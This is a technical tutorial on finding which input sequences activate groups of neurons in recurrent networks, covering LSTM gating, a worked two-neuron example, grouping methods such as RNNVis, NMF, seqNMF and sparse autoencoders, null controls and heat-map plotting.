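# Tracing which input sequences activate groups of neurons in recurrent networks

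## Recurrent neurons and why a still image does not explain them

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one item at a time, such as words, musical notes, slices of sound or the frames of a video game. At every step, it computes a new list of numbers from the incoming item and the previous list. This list is the network's hidden state, and a single number in it, followed over time, is a neuron (many papers call it a "unit" or "cell").

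Each hidden state in a recurrent network depends on the one before, so a neuron's current activity can depend on every input so far. Explaining why the neuron is active therefore requires finding a sequence of inputs, and that sequence usually affects many other neurons too. The practical task is to find the input sequences that produce a given activation pattern in a neuron group. A neuron group is a set of neurons chosen for study together, and an activation pattern is a condition on their values, such as all of them exceeding some threshold. The best-known tools for explaining neurons come from work on networks that classify single images, and they need a fair amount of rework before they apply to recurrent networks.

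### The update and the table it produces

Every recurrent network has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state left over from the previous step, and $h_t$ is the new hidden state, a list of $D$ numbers. Training fixes the weights inside $F$, and the network then applies the same $F$ at every step. Three steps written out in full look like this:

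$$h_3 = F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

The starting state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$ make up the history at time $t$. The first input, $x_1$, can affect $h_3$ only through $h_1$ and $h_2$.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which presents a tool for browsing hidden states, describes the usual arrangement for text. A lookup converts each word into a vector $x_t$, the update produces $h_t$, and a final layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for every possible next word. In a network like this, earlier words can affect the prediction only through the hidden state, so it is the natural place to look. Networks often stack several recurrent layers, each with its own hidden state.

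The analysis below starts from a table, made by running a sequence of $T$ steps through a network of $D$ neurons and recording the hidden state after each step. Each of the $T$ rows is the whole hidden state at one step, and each of the $D$ columns is one neuron's values over time. Fifty words and 200 neurons give 10,000 numbers. The rows are in time order, but the order of the columns is arbitrary because, as Strobelt and colleagues point out, the model makes no use of which neuron is next to which. In a picture, by contrast, neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. A second sequence gives a second table, usually with a different number of rows.

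### Cell state and gates in the LSTM

The most studied recurrent network is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed it to get around the difficulty of training earlier recurrent networks, according to *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). An LSTM carries forward two lists of numbers, a hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. The cell state serves as the long-term store, and three sets of learned gates control what enters it, what stays in it and what comes out.

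The equations below follow the standard form in *LSTM* (2015), without its optional "peephole" terms (extra connections from the cell state to the gates). $W$ marks weights on the previous hidden state, $V$ marks weights on the input, and $b$ marks constants:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
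o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c) && \text{candidate value}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each gate is a list of fractions, one per neuron. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

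The fifth line matters most. It sets the new cell value to a fraction $f_t$ of the old one plus a fraction $i_t$ of the candidate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the limiting case, in which the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 0, and the stored value passes unchanged through any number of steps. If the input gate stays at 0, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves about 90% of a stored value after ten steps, and one of 0.9 leaves about 35%. The gates depend on $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so the same word can overwrite a stored value in one context and leave it intact in another.

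The last line means that a neuron can look silent in a plot of the hidden state while its cell holds a large value. Suppose a cell holds the value 2 while its output gate stands at 0.05. The matching entry of the hidden state is then $0.05 \times \tanh(2)$, or about 0.05. When the gate opens some steps later, the entry jumps, but the input that gave the cell its value may have come much earlier. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states, as one would expect from the equation, though they report this from experience with their tool and give no measurement.

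Recurrent layers are in use again, in newer forms, in hybrid language models, which interleave them with fewer attention layers. An attention layer keeps an explicit cache of the past text, whereas a recurrent layer compresses it into a state of fixed size. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports three recurrent layers for each attention layer in the Qwen3.5 models it studied, and only four attention layers among 40 in its Granite 4.0 models. The 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, which Kimi announced in July 2026, is also a hybrid of this kind. Its recurrent component is Kimi Delta Attention, which *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) presents as a way to make better use of limited "finite-state RNN memory".

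### Two neurons and three inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the difficulties concrete. It has two neurons, both starting at zero, and no gates:

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three possible inputs are A, B and a blank, represented by the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). $V$ is the identity matrix, so A adds 1 to neuron 1, B adds 1 to neuron 2, and the blank adds nothing. The first row of $W$ means that neuron 1 keeps nine tenths of its value at each step and receives nothing from neuron 2. The second row means that neuron 2 keeps half of its own value and also receives half of neuron 1's previous value.

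In the activation pattern, both neurons are at 0.8 or more at the last step. Here are the recorded tables for two sequences that contain the same two inputs.

| Sequence | Step | Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A,B | 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A,B | 2 | B | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B,A | 1 | B | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B,A | 2 | A | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The sequence A,B ends at (0.9, 1.5), which has the pattern, while B,A ends at (1.0, 0.5), which does not. When A comes first, neuron 1 adds half its value to neuron 2 at the same step that B adds 1. When B comes first, its contribution to neuron 2 has halved by the end, and A comes too late for neuron 1 to add anything to neuron 2.

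### What the image methods show

In a network that classifies photographs, information runs one way, from the pixels through the layers to the output, and the network keeps nothing from one photograph to the next. Each photograph alone therefore determines every activation, and the standard image methods rely on this.

Feature visualisation produces one synthetic picture per neuron. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel (how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly). It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeats these two steps many times. If the final picture shows something recognisable, such as a curve at a particular angle, a researcher can hypothesise that the neuron detects it.

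A saliency map starts from a real picture and uses the same kind of gradient, but does not alter the picture to change the activation. Its colours show how strongly the neuron or output depends on each pixel. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on explaining the behaviour of game-playing networks, treats such maps as a way to trace causes backwards through the layers, from an activation to the inputs responsible for it. This slightly overstates what the maps show, since a gradient only describes the effect of a small change, but most people use them this way.

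Activation maps come closest to answering the question about groups. In many image networks, each layer has a spatial grid with a list of activations at every position. Matrix factorisation can sort these activations into a few groups that tend to be active together. Overlaying each group on the image in its own colour then divides the image into object-like regions. In a frame from a platform game, one group might cover the walls and another the hazards.

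A hidden state of $D$ numbers has no such grid, so there is no picture to lay the colours over. One could still apply the other two methods by feeding a recurrent network a single input, starting from zeros. This would accurately show what the neurons do at the first step, but that is the only step at which the network has no history.

### Where they break down

In the small network, the input that activates the group depends on what came before, so a single picture of "the input that this group responds to" would have to show three incompatible things. If A has just arrived, the state is (1, 0), and B activates the group. If B has just arrived, the state is (0, 1), and no input activates it: A leads to (1.0, 0.5), B to (0, 1.5), and a blank to (0, 0.5). After A,A the state is (1.9, 0.5), and any input activates it, even a blank.

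Saliency for the latest input alone does no better. The gradient of neuron 2 with respect to the newest input is 1 in the direction of B and 0 in the direction of A, whatever came before. The last-step maps for A,B and B,A are therefore identical, although only one sequence has the pattern, and they omit the earlier step that distinguishes the two.

Timing matters as well as order. With one blank between A and B, the sequence ends at (0.81, 1.70), which barely has the pattern. With two blanks, it ends at about (0.73, 1.76), which doesn't have the pattern because neuron 1 has decayed too far. The inputs and their order are the same in both cases, so a description that lists only which inputs must appear and in what order leaves out the timing that the network depends on.

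Very different histories can also end in the same pattern. Only one of the nine possible two-input sequences, A,B, produces it, but nine of the 27 three-input sequences do. Among those nine, A,A,blank ends at (1.71, 1.20) without any B, while B,A,B needs its final B. Two sequences can even end in the same state. Both blank,A,B and A,B end at exactly (0.9, 1.5), and the network will behave identically after either one, so its later activity can't be used to distinguish them.

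Image neurons have a version of this problem too, since one neuron may respond to both cat faces and car bonnets, and a single synthetic picture will then show one or blend them. The problem is much worse for sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ possible histories of ten words, which all have to fit into a state of the same fixed size. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that in current hybrid models many tokens (the word fragments that make up the input) can contribute to the same entries of the state, so an entry need not correspond to any particular word or fact. A single best-activating sequence is at most one example from a large family, and a researcher who has found it still has to find out what the others look like.

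Feature visualisation is also harder with words, because it depends on changing the input a little at a time. A pixel can become slightly brighter and the image is still an image at every stage of the search, but words are discrete and cannot be changed gradually. A text network converts each word into a vector, and it is possible to compute a gradient with respect to that vector, but a step along the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no word in the vocabulary.

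Treating a network's input as a vector that may take any value can produce an answer the network would never receive. In the small network, the single input (0.8, 0.8) produces the pattern in one step from zero, but it is not a permitted input. The closest permitted inputs are A and B, which lead to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so rounding to either one does not produce the pattern. The shortest permitted sequence that does has two steps. Networks that take in sound or video do not have this problem because their inputs can be adjusted slightly, so how serious it is depends on the data.

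The last difficulty concerns agents, which are programs that choose actions that affect their later inputs. *Saliency as causality* gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light comes on and the agent's visual neurons become active. The action caused this activity, but no connection inside the network runs from the action to those neurons. Instead, the action changed the environment, which then changed the agent's input, a route the draft calls external memory.

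Gradients can propagate backwards through a recurrent network, one time step at a time, because every operation in it is differentiable. Most environments are not differentiable, so the gradients stop at the network's inputs. The draft is still missing some statistics, but this argument does not depend on them.

Suppose that neuron 1 in the small network opens a door whenever it rises to 0.8, and that the next input is then B. A single A now produces the sequence A,B, and neuron 2 ends at 1.5. Only 0.5 of that comes from A through the weights in $W$. The other 1.0 comes from input B, and a gradient would attribute it only to B, even though A caused B.

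Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out in their slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, that optimising synthetic frames to excite a neuron in an agent may yield sequences that no real environment would produce. In a game, the screen often shows the results of what the agent has done, such as where it stands or which door is open, and an unrealistic frame loses that information. These researchers propose, as the draft does, training a differentiable simulator of the environment, so that gradients can pass through it and the optimised sequences stay close to ones the environment could produce.

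## Recording the network and choosing the neuron groups

Before looking for the inputs that activate a neuron group, a researcher has to run the network on some data, record its neurons' activations and decide which neurons belong together. Grouping methods return groups even from random noise, so the researcher needs to record the activations carefully and check the groups before interpreting them.

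### What to record

A plain recurrent network has only a hidden state to save. For an LSTM, the cell state and the three gates are also worth saving, because a closed output gate can hide a large value stored in the cell. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* presents RNNVis, a tool that groups an LSTM's neurons by changes in their cell states. With five values per neuron, a layer of 200 neurons produces 1,000 numbers per step, which is few enough to save them all.

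Some recurrent networks take in images or game boards, and their hidden state is a stack of grids, one per channel. Each neuron is one channel at one position. The network applies the same weights at every position, so it makes sense to group whole channels, as researchers did by hand for a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Saving only each channel's average would take less space but lose the positions, which usually matter in a game.

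The recurrent layers in current language models are much bigger. Their state is a matrix for each of several heads, which are parallel memories within one layer. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe a layer with 16 heads and a 128 × 128 matrix in each, so one layer holds

$$16 \times 128 \times 128 = 262{,}144$$

values. The largest LSTM in the RNNVis study had 1,500 neurons per layer. Hatamizadeh and colleagues keep the state in 32-bit precision, so a full recording of one layer takes about a megabyte per token. Five thousand passages of a thousand tokens would take about five terabytes.

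There is a cheaper way, because each token changes the matrix by a simple rule:

$$S_t = (I - k_t e_t^\top)\, D_t\, S_{t-1} + k_t z_t^\top$$

$D_t$ shrinks each row of the old matrix by its own factor. The layer then uses $e_t$ to erase some of the old content and writes the new content $z_t$ under the key $k_t$, a list of numbers that works as an address. For each head, $k_t$, $e_t$, $z_t$ and the diagonal of $D_t$ each contain 128 numbers, so 512 numbers per token describe the whole change to the matrix's 16,384 values. Saving these numbers and replaying the rule from a matrix of zeros recovers the matrix at any step, and takes one thirty-second of the space needed to save the full matrix at every token. The shrinking factors need full precision because they are multiplied together over the whole sequence, so small errors build up.

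A single entry in such a matrix is not a very natural choice of neuron. The layer reads its memory by taking a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, so later layers usually depend on a pattern spread over many entries.

### Data, scaling and resets

The recording should cover the kinds of input that the network receives in use, plus extra examples of anything rare that the researcher cares about. RNNVis's developers studied a GRU, a gated network similar to an LSTM, that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Words like "bad" and "worst" were missing from the groups that the tool displayed. The training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one, and the words appeared after the developers balanced the data and retrained the network. The problem there was in the training data, but a recording with too few negative reviews could leave the same gap even if the network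 had been trained on balanced data.

Scaling matters because many grouping methods give more weight to neurons that vary more. Hidden-state values in an LSTM stay between −1 and 1, but a cell state can grow well beyond that, and one cell that ranges up to 20 can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. The usual fix is to subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This also gives a neuron that barely varies as much influence as any other, so it is sensible to drop nearly constant neurons first.

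Resets also make it easy to miscalculate how an input changed the state. The state normally returns to zero at the start of each sequence, and software often packs many sequences end to end. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do this and reset the state at every boundary. Suppose the two-neuron network from the previous section receives A,B and then, after a reset, B,A. The recorded state is (0.9, 1.5) at the end of the first sequence and (0, 1.0) after the first input of the second. A script that subtracts neighbouring rows would compute B's effect as (−0.9, −0.5), when B actually added (0, 1.0) to a state of zero.

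Each row of the recording needs a sequence number and a step number so that no calculation crosses the boundary between sequences. The first few steps of each sequence can also be misleading, because many neurons are moving away from zero at the same time. A method may report these neurons as a group when they have only the start of the text in common.

### Grouping neurons by the words that change them

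One simple way to form a group is to pick a phrase and take the neurons that stay above a threshold throughout it, but then the researcher has to know which phrase to pick. RNNVis needs no phrase. For each word $x$ it takes every occurrence in the recording and averages the change in the state at that step:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = x} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of occurrences. The result, called the expected response, is a list with one number per neuron. For an LSTM, $c_t$ replaces $h_t$.

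The sequences A,B and B,A give these expected responses in the small network:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| B | −0.05 | 1.25 |

So neuron 1 goes with A and neuron 2 goes with B. For thousands of words and hundreds of neurons, RNNVis does this matching with spectral co-clustering. The algorithm treats words and neurons as points in a graph, uses the expected response as the strength of the link between each word and neuron, and tries to cut the graph where the links are weak. To do this, it rescales the table's rows and columns, uses the rescaled table's leading singular vectors to place words and neurons in one common space, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm there. Each neuron group is paired with a group of words, which serves as a rough label.

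One LSTM had 200 neurons per layer and predicted the next word of news text. With ten clusters, one word group consisted of prepositions, another of modal verbs such as "would" and "could", and a third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. These groups are believable, and nobody had trained the network on parts of speech. The evidence that they help people is weaker. Four interviewees used the tool to guess which of two sentiment models was better, and all four were right. Random guessing would produce that result one time in 16.

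The main weakness of averaging over single steps is that it can't show delayed effects, which are most of the reason for studying a recurrent network. In the small table, the expected response of neuron 2 to A is −0.25, although A raises neuron 2 by 0.5 one step later. That rise counts towards B, because B is the input at that step, and the −0.25 comes entirely from the fading effect of an earlier B.

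Averaging also hides the effect of context. In RNNVis's sentence display, "though" has a much larger effect on one neuron group in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped. Reporting the spread of each response next to its mean would help. The spread was wider in a plain recurrent network than in an LSTM, so the plain network's averages are probably less trustworthy.

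A smaller problem is that standard spectral co-clustering expects link strengths of zero or more, but responses can be negative. Taking absolute values would group "worst" with "excellent", even though the two words push the same neurons in nearly opposite directions in the retrained sentiment model.

### Directions instead of sets

A neuron can take part in several groups, and clustering usually forces it into one. Principal component analysis, or PCA, avoids this by describing a group as a direction, meaning a weight for every neuron. The group's activity at time $t$ is

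$$g_t = w^\top (h_t - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state. PCA picks the unit-length $w$ that makes $g_t$ vary as much as possible, then picks another in the same way at right angles to it, and so on. It is fast, it has a single answer in most cases, and it is a good first look at how many directions the network uses.

PCA's directions are at right angles for mathematical convenience, but the directions of a network's groups may not be. For example, one group might track quotation marks using neurons 1 and 2, while another tracks brackets using neurons 2 and 3. Their directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which are 60 degrees apart. If the two groups vary independently and equally, PCA returns (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), up to length and sign. These are the sum and difference of the two groups' directions.

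Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the requirement that directions be at right angles and looks for directions whose activities are statistically independent. It usually does this by searching for activities whose distribution is as unlike a bell curve as possible, because mixing several independent signals tends to produce a bell curve. ICA could recover both groups in the example if quotes and brackets appear independently, though in real text they may not. Its components also have no natural order, and different starting points can lead to different answers.

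### Splitting positive from negative activity

Directions with both positive and negative weights are hard to read, because a group's activity can be near zero when several of its neurons are strongly active and cancel out. Non-negative matrix factorisation rules out cancelling. It approximates the recorded table $X$ as

$$X_{t,d} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{t,k}\, g_{k,d}, \qquad a_{t,k} \ge 0,\quad g_{k,d} \ge 0$$

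where $g_{k,d}$ is the weight of neuron $d$ in group $k$ and $a_{t,k}$ is how active the group is at step $t$. Groups can only add to one another, so each tends to cover a separate part of the activity. This is the factorisation behind many activation maps in image networks, whose activations are often non-negative already.

Hidden states are not. Sums of products of non-negative numbers can never reproduce a value of −0.8; the closest they get is 0, and all negative activity would end up in the error. The fix is to turn each neuron into two columns:

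$$h^{+} = \max(h, 0), \qquad h^{-} = \max(-h, 0)$$

A value of 0.6 becomes (0.6, 0) and a value of −0.8 becomes (0, 0.8). This removes negative numbers while keeping silent neurons at zero, whereas adding 1 to every value would make a silent neuron look half active and a strongly negative one look silent. Taking absolute values would merge positive and negative activity, which often mean different things. In the next-word LSTM, RNNVis's users found two neurons that both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. After splitting, the positive half of one neuron can be grouped with the negative half of the other. RNNVis's bar display also keeps positive and negative sums separate.

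The splitting has to happen before any means are subtracted, or "positive" will mean "above average" instead of "above zero". It also doubles the number of columns, and the factorisation doesn't use the fact that the two halves of a neuron are never active together. Like ICA, the factorisation can give different results from different starting points.

### Groups defined by firing order

Shuffling the rows of the table would not change the groups that any of the methods so far find, although RNNVis must compute the differences between neighbouring rows before the shuffle. It is strange to ignore order in a network designed to process sequences. For example, if five neurons become active one after another, each for a single step, PCA over those five steps finds four equally important components with arbitrary directions, and none of them represents the sequence.

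Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. If an animal does the same thing on every trial, they can line up the trials and average them. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* is about the harder cases, such as sleep or learning, in which no outside event marks when a sequence begins. Its method, seqNMF, extends non-negative factorisation by giving each group a short time course for every neuron:

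$$X_{t,d} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} H_{t-\ell,\,k}\; W_{\ell,k,d}$$

$W_{\ell,k,d}$ is the activity of neuron $d$ $\ell$ steps after group $k$ starts, and $H$ marks when each group starts and how strongly. If neurons 5, 2 and 9 fire in that order, one group can hold the whole pattern in its first three steps. The same neurons firing in reverse order would be a different group.

*Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* describes a penalty that favours simpler factorisations during fitting, and a "sequenciness" score calculated by shuffling the time steps. The score ranges from 0, where synchronous activity accounts for everything the groups explain, to 1, where it accounts for none of it. The study used seqNMF because young birds' songs were too variable to align, and free text is similarly hard to align.

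The fixed timing of seqNMF is probably its biggest limitation for recurrent networks. A group that turns on at one quotation mark and off at the next may stay active for four words or forty, and seqNMF would need a separate pattern for each length. It is better suited to networks that process music, speech or movement at a steady rate. It also has many parameters to fit. With 200 neurons split into 400 columns, 10 groups and a window of 20 steps, there are already 80,000 weights.

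Tensor component analysis is an option when the researcher can line sequences up, for example by cutting out the 20 steps around every full stop. The recording becomes a three-way table of neurons, time steps and sequences (trials, in neuroscience). *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* gives the formula, here for neuron $n$, time $t$ and trial $k$:

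$$X_{n,t,k} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_n^{r}\, b_t^{r}\, a_k^{r}$$

Component $r$ has a weight for each neuron, one time course, and a strength for each trial. In that study, the trials were aligned to the moment of the animal's choice. The components need not be orthogonal, as *Discovering optimal features for neuron-type identification from extracellular recordings* notes, and there is a non-negative version. The trial strengths are the most useful addition. According to *WormTensor*, researchers have used them to follow gradual changes in mouse brain activity during learning, and one could do the same with checkpoints saved during a network's training.

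However, all neurons in a component share one time course, so a single component can't contain a firing order. The order shows up only when several components peak at different times. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) argues more generally that looking for fixed patterns of co-active neurons may miss sequences. Its method, sliceTCA, allows other kinds of component, including one in which every neuron has its own time course and only the overall strength varies between trials.

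### Sparse autoencoders on a matrix state

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild a recorded state from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or atom, is a weighted combination of state values, so it counts as a neuron group. Sparse autoencoders usually work on lists of numbers, but the preprint *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapts them to matrix states, mainly those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid language model.

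The model's recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet-2, in which each token also writes a single outer product $k_t v_t^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of entry $i$ of one list and entry $j$ of another. Young gives the atoms the same shape. Training minimises

$$\Big\| (S_t - M) - \sum_{i \in \text{top } 32} \alpha_i\, u_i w_i^\top \Big\|^2$$

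plus a term that revives unused atoms. $M$ is the average state, $u_i w_i^\top$ is an atom, and the sum includes only the 32 atoms with the largest coefficients $\alpha_i$. An atom needs 256 numbers, where an unrestricted 128 × 128 pattern would need 16,384. More to the point, an atom can stand in for one of the layer's own writes.

Young used 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each, 80% for training and 20% for validation. In the layer 9 head that Young studied most, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on the validation data. Young divides these into 222 "registers", which point in loosely the same direction as the layer's writes, and 94 "bundles", which do not. The match for registers is weak, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 would be a perfect match), but unused atoms score close to zero. Some atoms have readable triggers. For example, one fires at punctuation beside list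 numbers, and another on fragments of newly introduced names.

To test an atom, Young replaces the layer's write with the scaled atom at a position where the atom is active, then lets the model continue. At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, this kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original than deleting the write did. Young had picked the head for its clear split between registers and bundles, but the other active heads in layer 9 gave similar results, averaging 89%.

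This is decent evidence that the atoms carry something the model uses, but doing better than deletion is a weak test. The most likely next token still changed at around 40% of an atom's positions with the atom in place, against 63 to 70% after deletion. The special shape also seems to matter less than one might expect. An ordinary sparse autoencoder did equally well on the same head (91.4% against 91.3%) when its rebuilt state was afterwards reduced to a single outer product. The matched shape gained 6.6 percentage points on Mamba-2, which has a different update rule, but neither version beat chance on RWKV-7.

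Young also reports that the first principal component of the writes points in a different direction from three example registers. The comparison is weak because one component could hardly match three different directions.

Young gives a formula for how much an added atom changes the score of a later token, using the decay since the write, the atom's match to the later query and its match to the token. The formula fits the measurements with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, but the fit, described in the appendix, uses a free scaling factor for each combination of prompt, atom and token, which makes a good fit much easier to get. In a separate test of 2,000 single writes, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.16.

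### How many groups, and whether they are real

RNNVis's users set the number of groups by hand. They chose ten for the LSTM that predicted words, and two for the sentiment network because they expected one positive and one negative group. This is fine for exploring, but getting two groups this way isn't evidence that the sentiment network has two.

A better method is to fit the groups on some sequences and measure the error on others. Each sequence should be kept whole in the split, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Even on held-out sequences, adding PCA components always reduces the error, because PCA reconstructs each row from that row's own values. The error is informative only if the researcher hides some neurons' values over blocks of time, estimates the groups' activity from the remaining neurons, and predicts the hidden values. Beyond some number of groups, those predictions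 usually stop improving.

Neither low reconstruction error nor similarity to the layer's writes guarantees useful groups. When Young applied the same method to a model with four billion parameters, the autoencoder rebuilt the state more accurately than for the small model, but its atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time. In DeltaNet, a layer type without the decay gate, the best-aligned atoms had a typical similarity of 0.997 to the writes and also did no better than chance.

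Repeating the fit with different random seeds takes little compute and can show that some groups are unstable. The researcher pairs each group from one run with its closest match in another and checks how similar they are. Across Young's seeds, the numbers of registers and bundles varied by only 4 to 12%, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms had a match with similarity above 0.9. The atom that fires beside list numbers therefore belongs to one run of the autoencoder and can't be treated as a fixed part of the model. If the network itself is retrained, its neuron numbering is arbitrary, so the groups have to be compared by their activity on the same inputs.

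Finally, groups need a comparison with data in which they should not exist. Slowly changing neurons often look related by accident, simply because each drifts up or down over a short recording. Different ways of scrambling the table test for different things:

| Change to the recording | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each neuron in time by its own random amount | Each neuron's values and most of its rhythm | Which neurons are active together, and their firing order |
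| Shuffle whole time steps | Which neurons are active together | Firing order |
| Shuffle each neuron separately | Each neuron's range of values | Everything else, including slow drift |

For clusters, components and atoms, shifting each neuron's activity in time is a better control than shuffling each neuron separately. Separate shuffling removes the slow drift that produces accidental groups, which makes the test too easy to pass. For seqNMF, which tests for order, shuffling whole time steps is more suitable. The shifts should wrap around within each sequence, after the first few steps are removed so that the initial rise from zero doesn't end up in the middle. If a method explains as much of the shifted recording as of the real one, its groups are not evidence that those neurons work together.

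## Plotting a group's activity over time

Once a researcher has chosen a neuron group, the next job is to see when it is active and what the network was receiving at the time. The two-neuron network is a convenient test for different kinds of plot, because the right answer is already known. This is its recording for the sequence A, blank, B:

| Step | Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
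| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | blank | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 0.81 | 1.70 |

Neuron 1 jumps at A and then decays slowly. Neuron 2 starts rising during the blank, because of the earlier A, and jumps at B. At the last step, the group barely meets its pattern's requirement that both neurons be at 0.8 or more.

### Heat maps and line plots

A heat map shows the recorded table with one row per neuron, one column per step and a colour for each value. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) use one in *DRLViz* to display 128 neurons over as many as 525 steps, with blue for negative values, orange for positive ones and grey near zero. They put the limit at roughly 1,200 steps and 1,000 neurons, beyond which a cell is smaller than a pixel.

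For A, blank, B, a heat map would show neuron 1's row fading a little and neuron 2's row getting much stronger. It wouldn't show whether the group has the pattern, because 0.81 and 0.79 look the same in colour. Strobelt and colleagues make the same complaint about heat maps in general, and add that heat maps draw attention to which rows are adjacent. The row order is arbitrary, so adjacency means nothing, but four neurons that are active together form a solid block if their rows happen to be neighbours and are easy to miss if they are scattered among 200 rows.

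LSTMVis therefore draws one line per neuron, with time on the horizontal axis and the neuron's value on the vertical axis. Strobelt and colleagues call this a parallel coordinates plot, treating each time step as an axis. All the lines appear in the same plot, so the order of the neurons no longer matters. The user sets a threshold, shown as a dashed line, and the tool highlights the neurons that stay above it throughout a chosen stretch of text. In the example, the two lines cross between the blank and B, and neuron 1's line ends almost on the threshold.

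The drawback is clutter, and Strobelt and colleagues found that layers of more than about 500 neurons became hard to read as a whole. They tested thinning out the lines automatically, for example with dimensionality reduction, but left this out because the results were harder to interpret. Instead, the user selects some neurons, and a shaded strip behind the words shows how many of them are above the threshold at each word. With a threshold of 0.8, the counts for A, blank and B are 1, 1 and 2. This strip is probably the most useful part of the display for someone studying a group, since it shows at a glance where the whole group is active.

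The two tools differ for understandable reasons. Jaunet and colleagues wanted to spot trends in a whole layer and line them up with other timelines, which suits a heat map. For a group of 20 or 30 neurons, lines are better because they show exact values and are few enough not to clutter the plot. In a heat map, all rows should share one colour scale centred on zero, or nearly constant neurons will look as active as the rest.

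### Sorting the rows

Sorting the rows of a heat map gives their order a meaning. DRLViz offers several rankings, including these two for neuron $i$ over $n$ steps:

$$\text{activation}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} |h_{t,i}|, \qquad \text{change}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$$

In the example, neuron 1 ranks first by activation (2.71 against 2.20), and neuron 2 ranks first by change (1.70 against 0.19). Another ranking compares a neuron's average inside a chosen interval with its average over the whole episode. This ranking is the most useful for finding neurons associated with a particular event.

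The most active neurons aren't necessarily the ones most involved in decisions, although Jaunet and colleagues describe them that way. A neuron stuck at 1 would rank highest while carrying no information about what has happened in the episode. In a simpler game, where an agent with 512 neurons collects health packs to survive, they set the less active half of its neurons to zero, and its average survival fell only from 504 steps to 494. But they give no result for zeroing a random half, so perhaps the agent just had many more neurons than it needed.

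Ranking neurons by a single number can also place neurons that are active at completely different times side by side. In *Rastermap*, Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024) sort neurons along one axis so that those with similar activity over time are close together. They developed the method for recordings of tens of thousands of neurons in mice and also applied it to artificial networks. In a heat map sorted this way (a sorted raster), neurons active together form a block, and neurons active one after another form a diagonal streak.

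*Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* is a recent example from neuroscience. It standardises each neuron's activity, fits Rastermap with a window that allows for time lags, and draws heat maps of the whole session and of the moments around each stimulus, choice and outcome. Rastermap's ordering of the neurons is only for display, and all the statistics use the unsorted data.

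Sorting neurons by when they peak can produce a pattern from nothing. Even if a recording is pure noise, the sorted heat map will always have a neat diagonal. A sensible precaution is to compute the order from one part of the data and plot another part in that order. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* computed its order from 500 seconds of one recording and 300 seconds of another, and found the sequences outside those windows too. This check takes little extra work with an artificial network, since the researcher can sort on half of the input sequences and plot the other half in the same order.

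### Bars for a whole group

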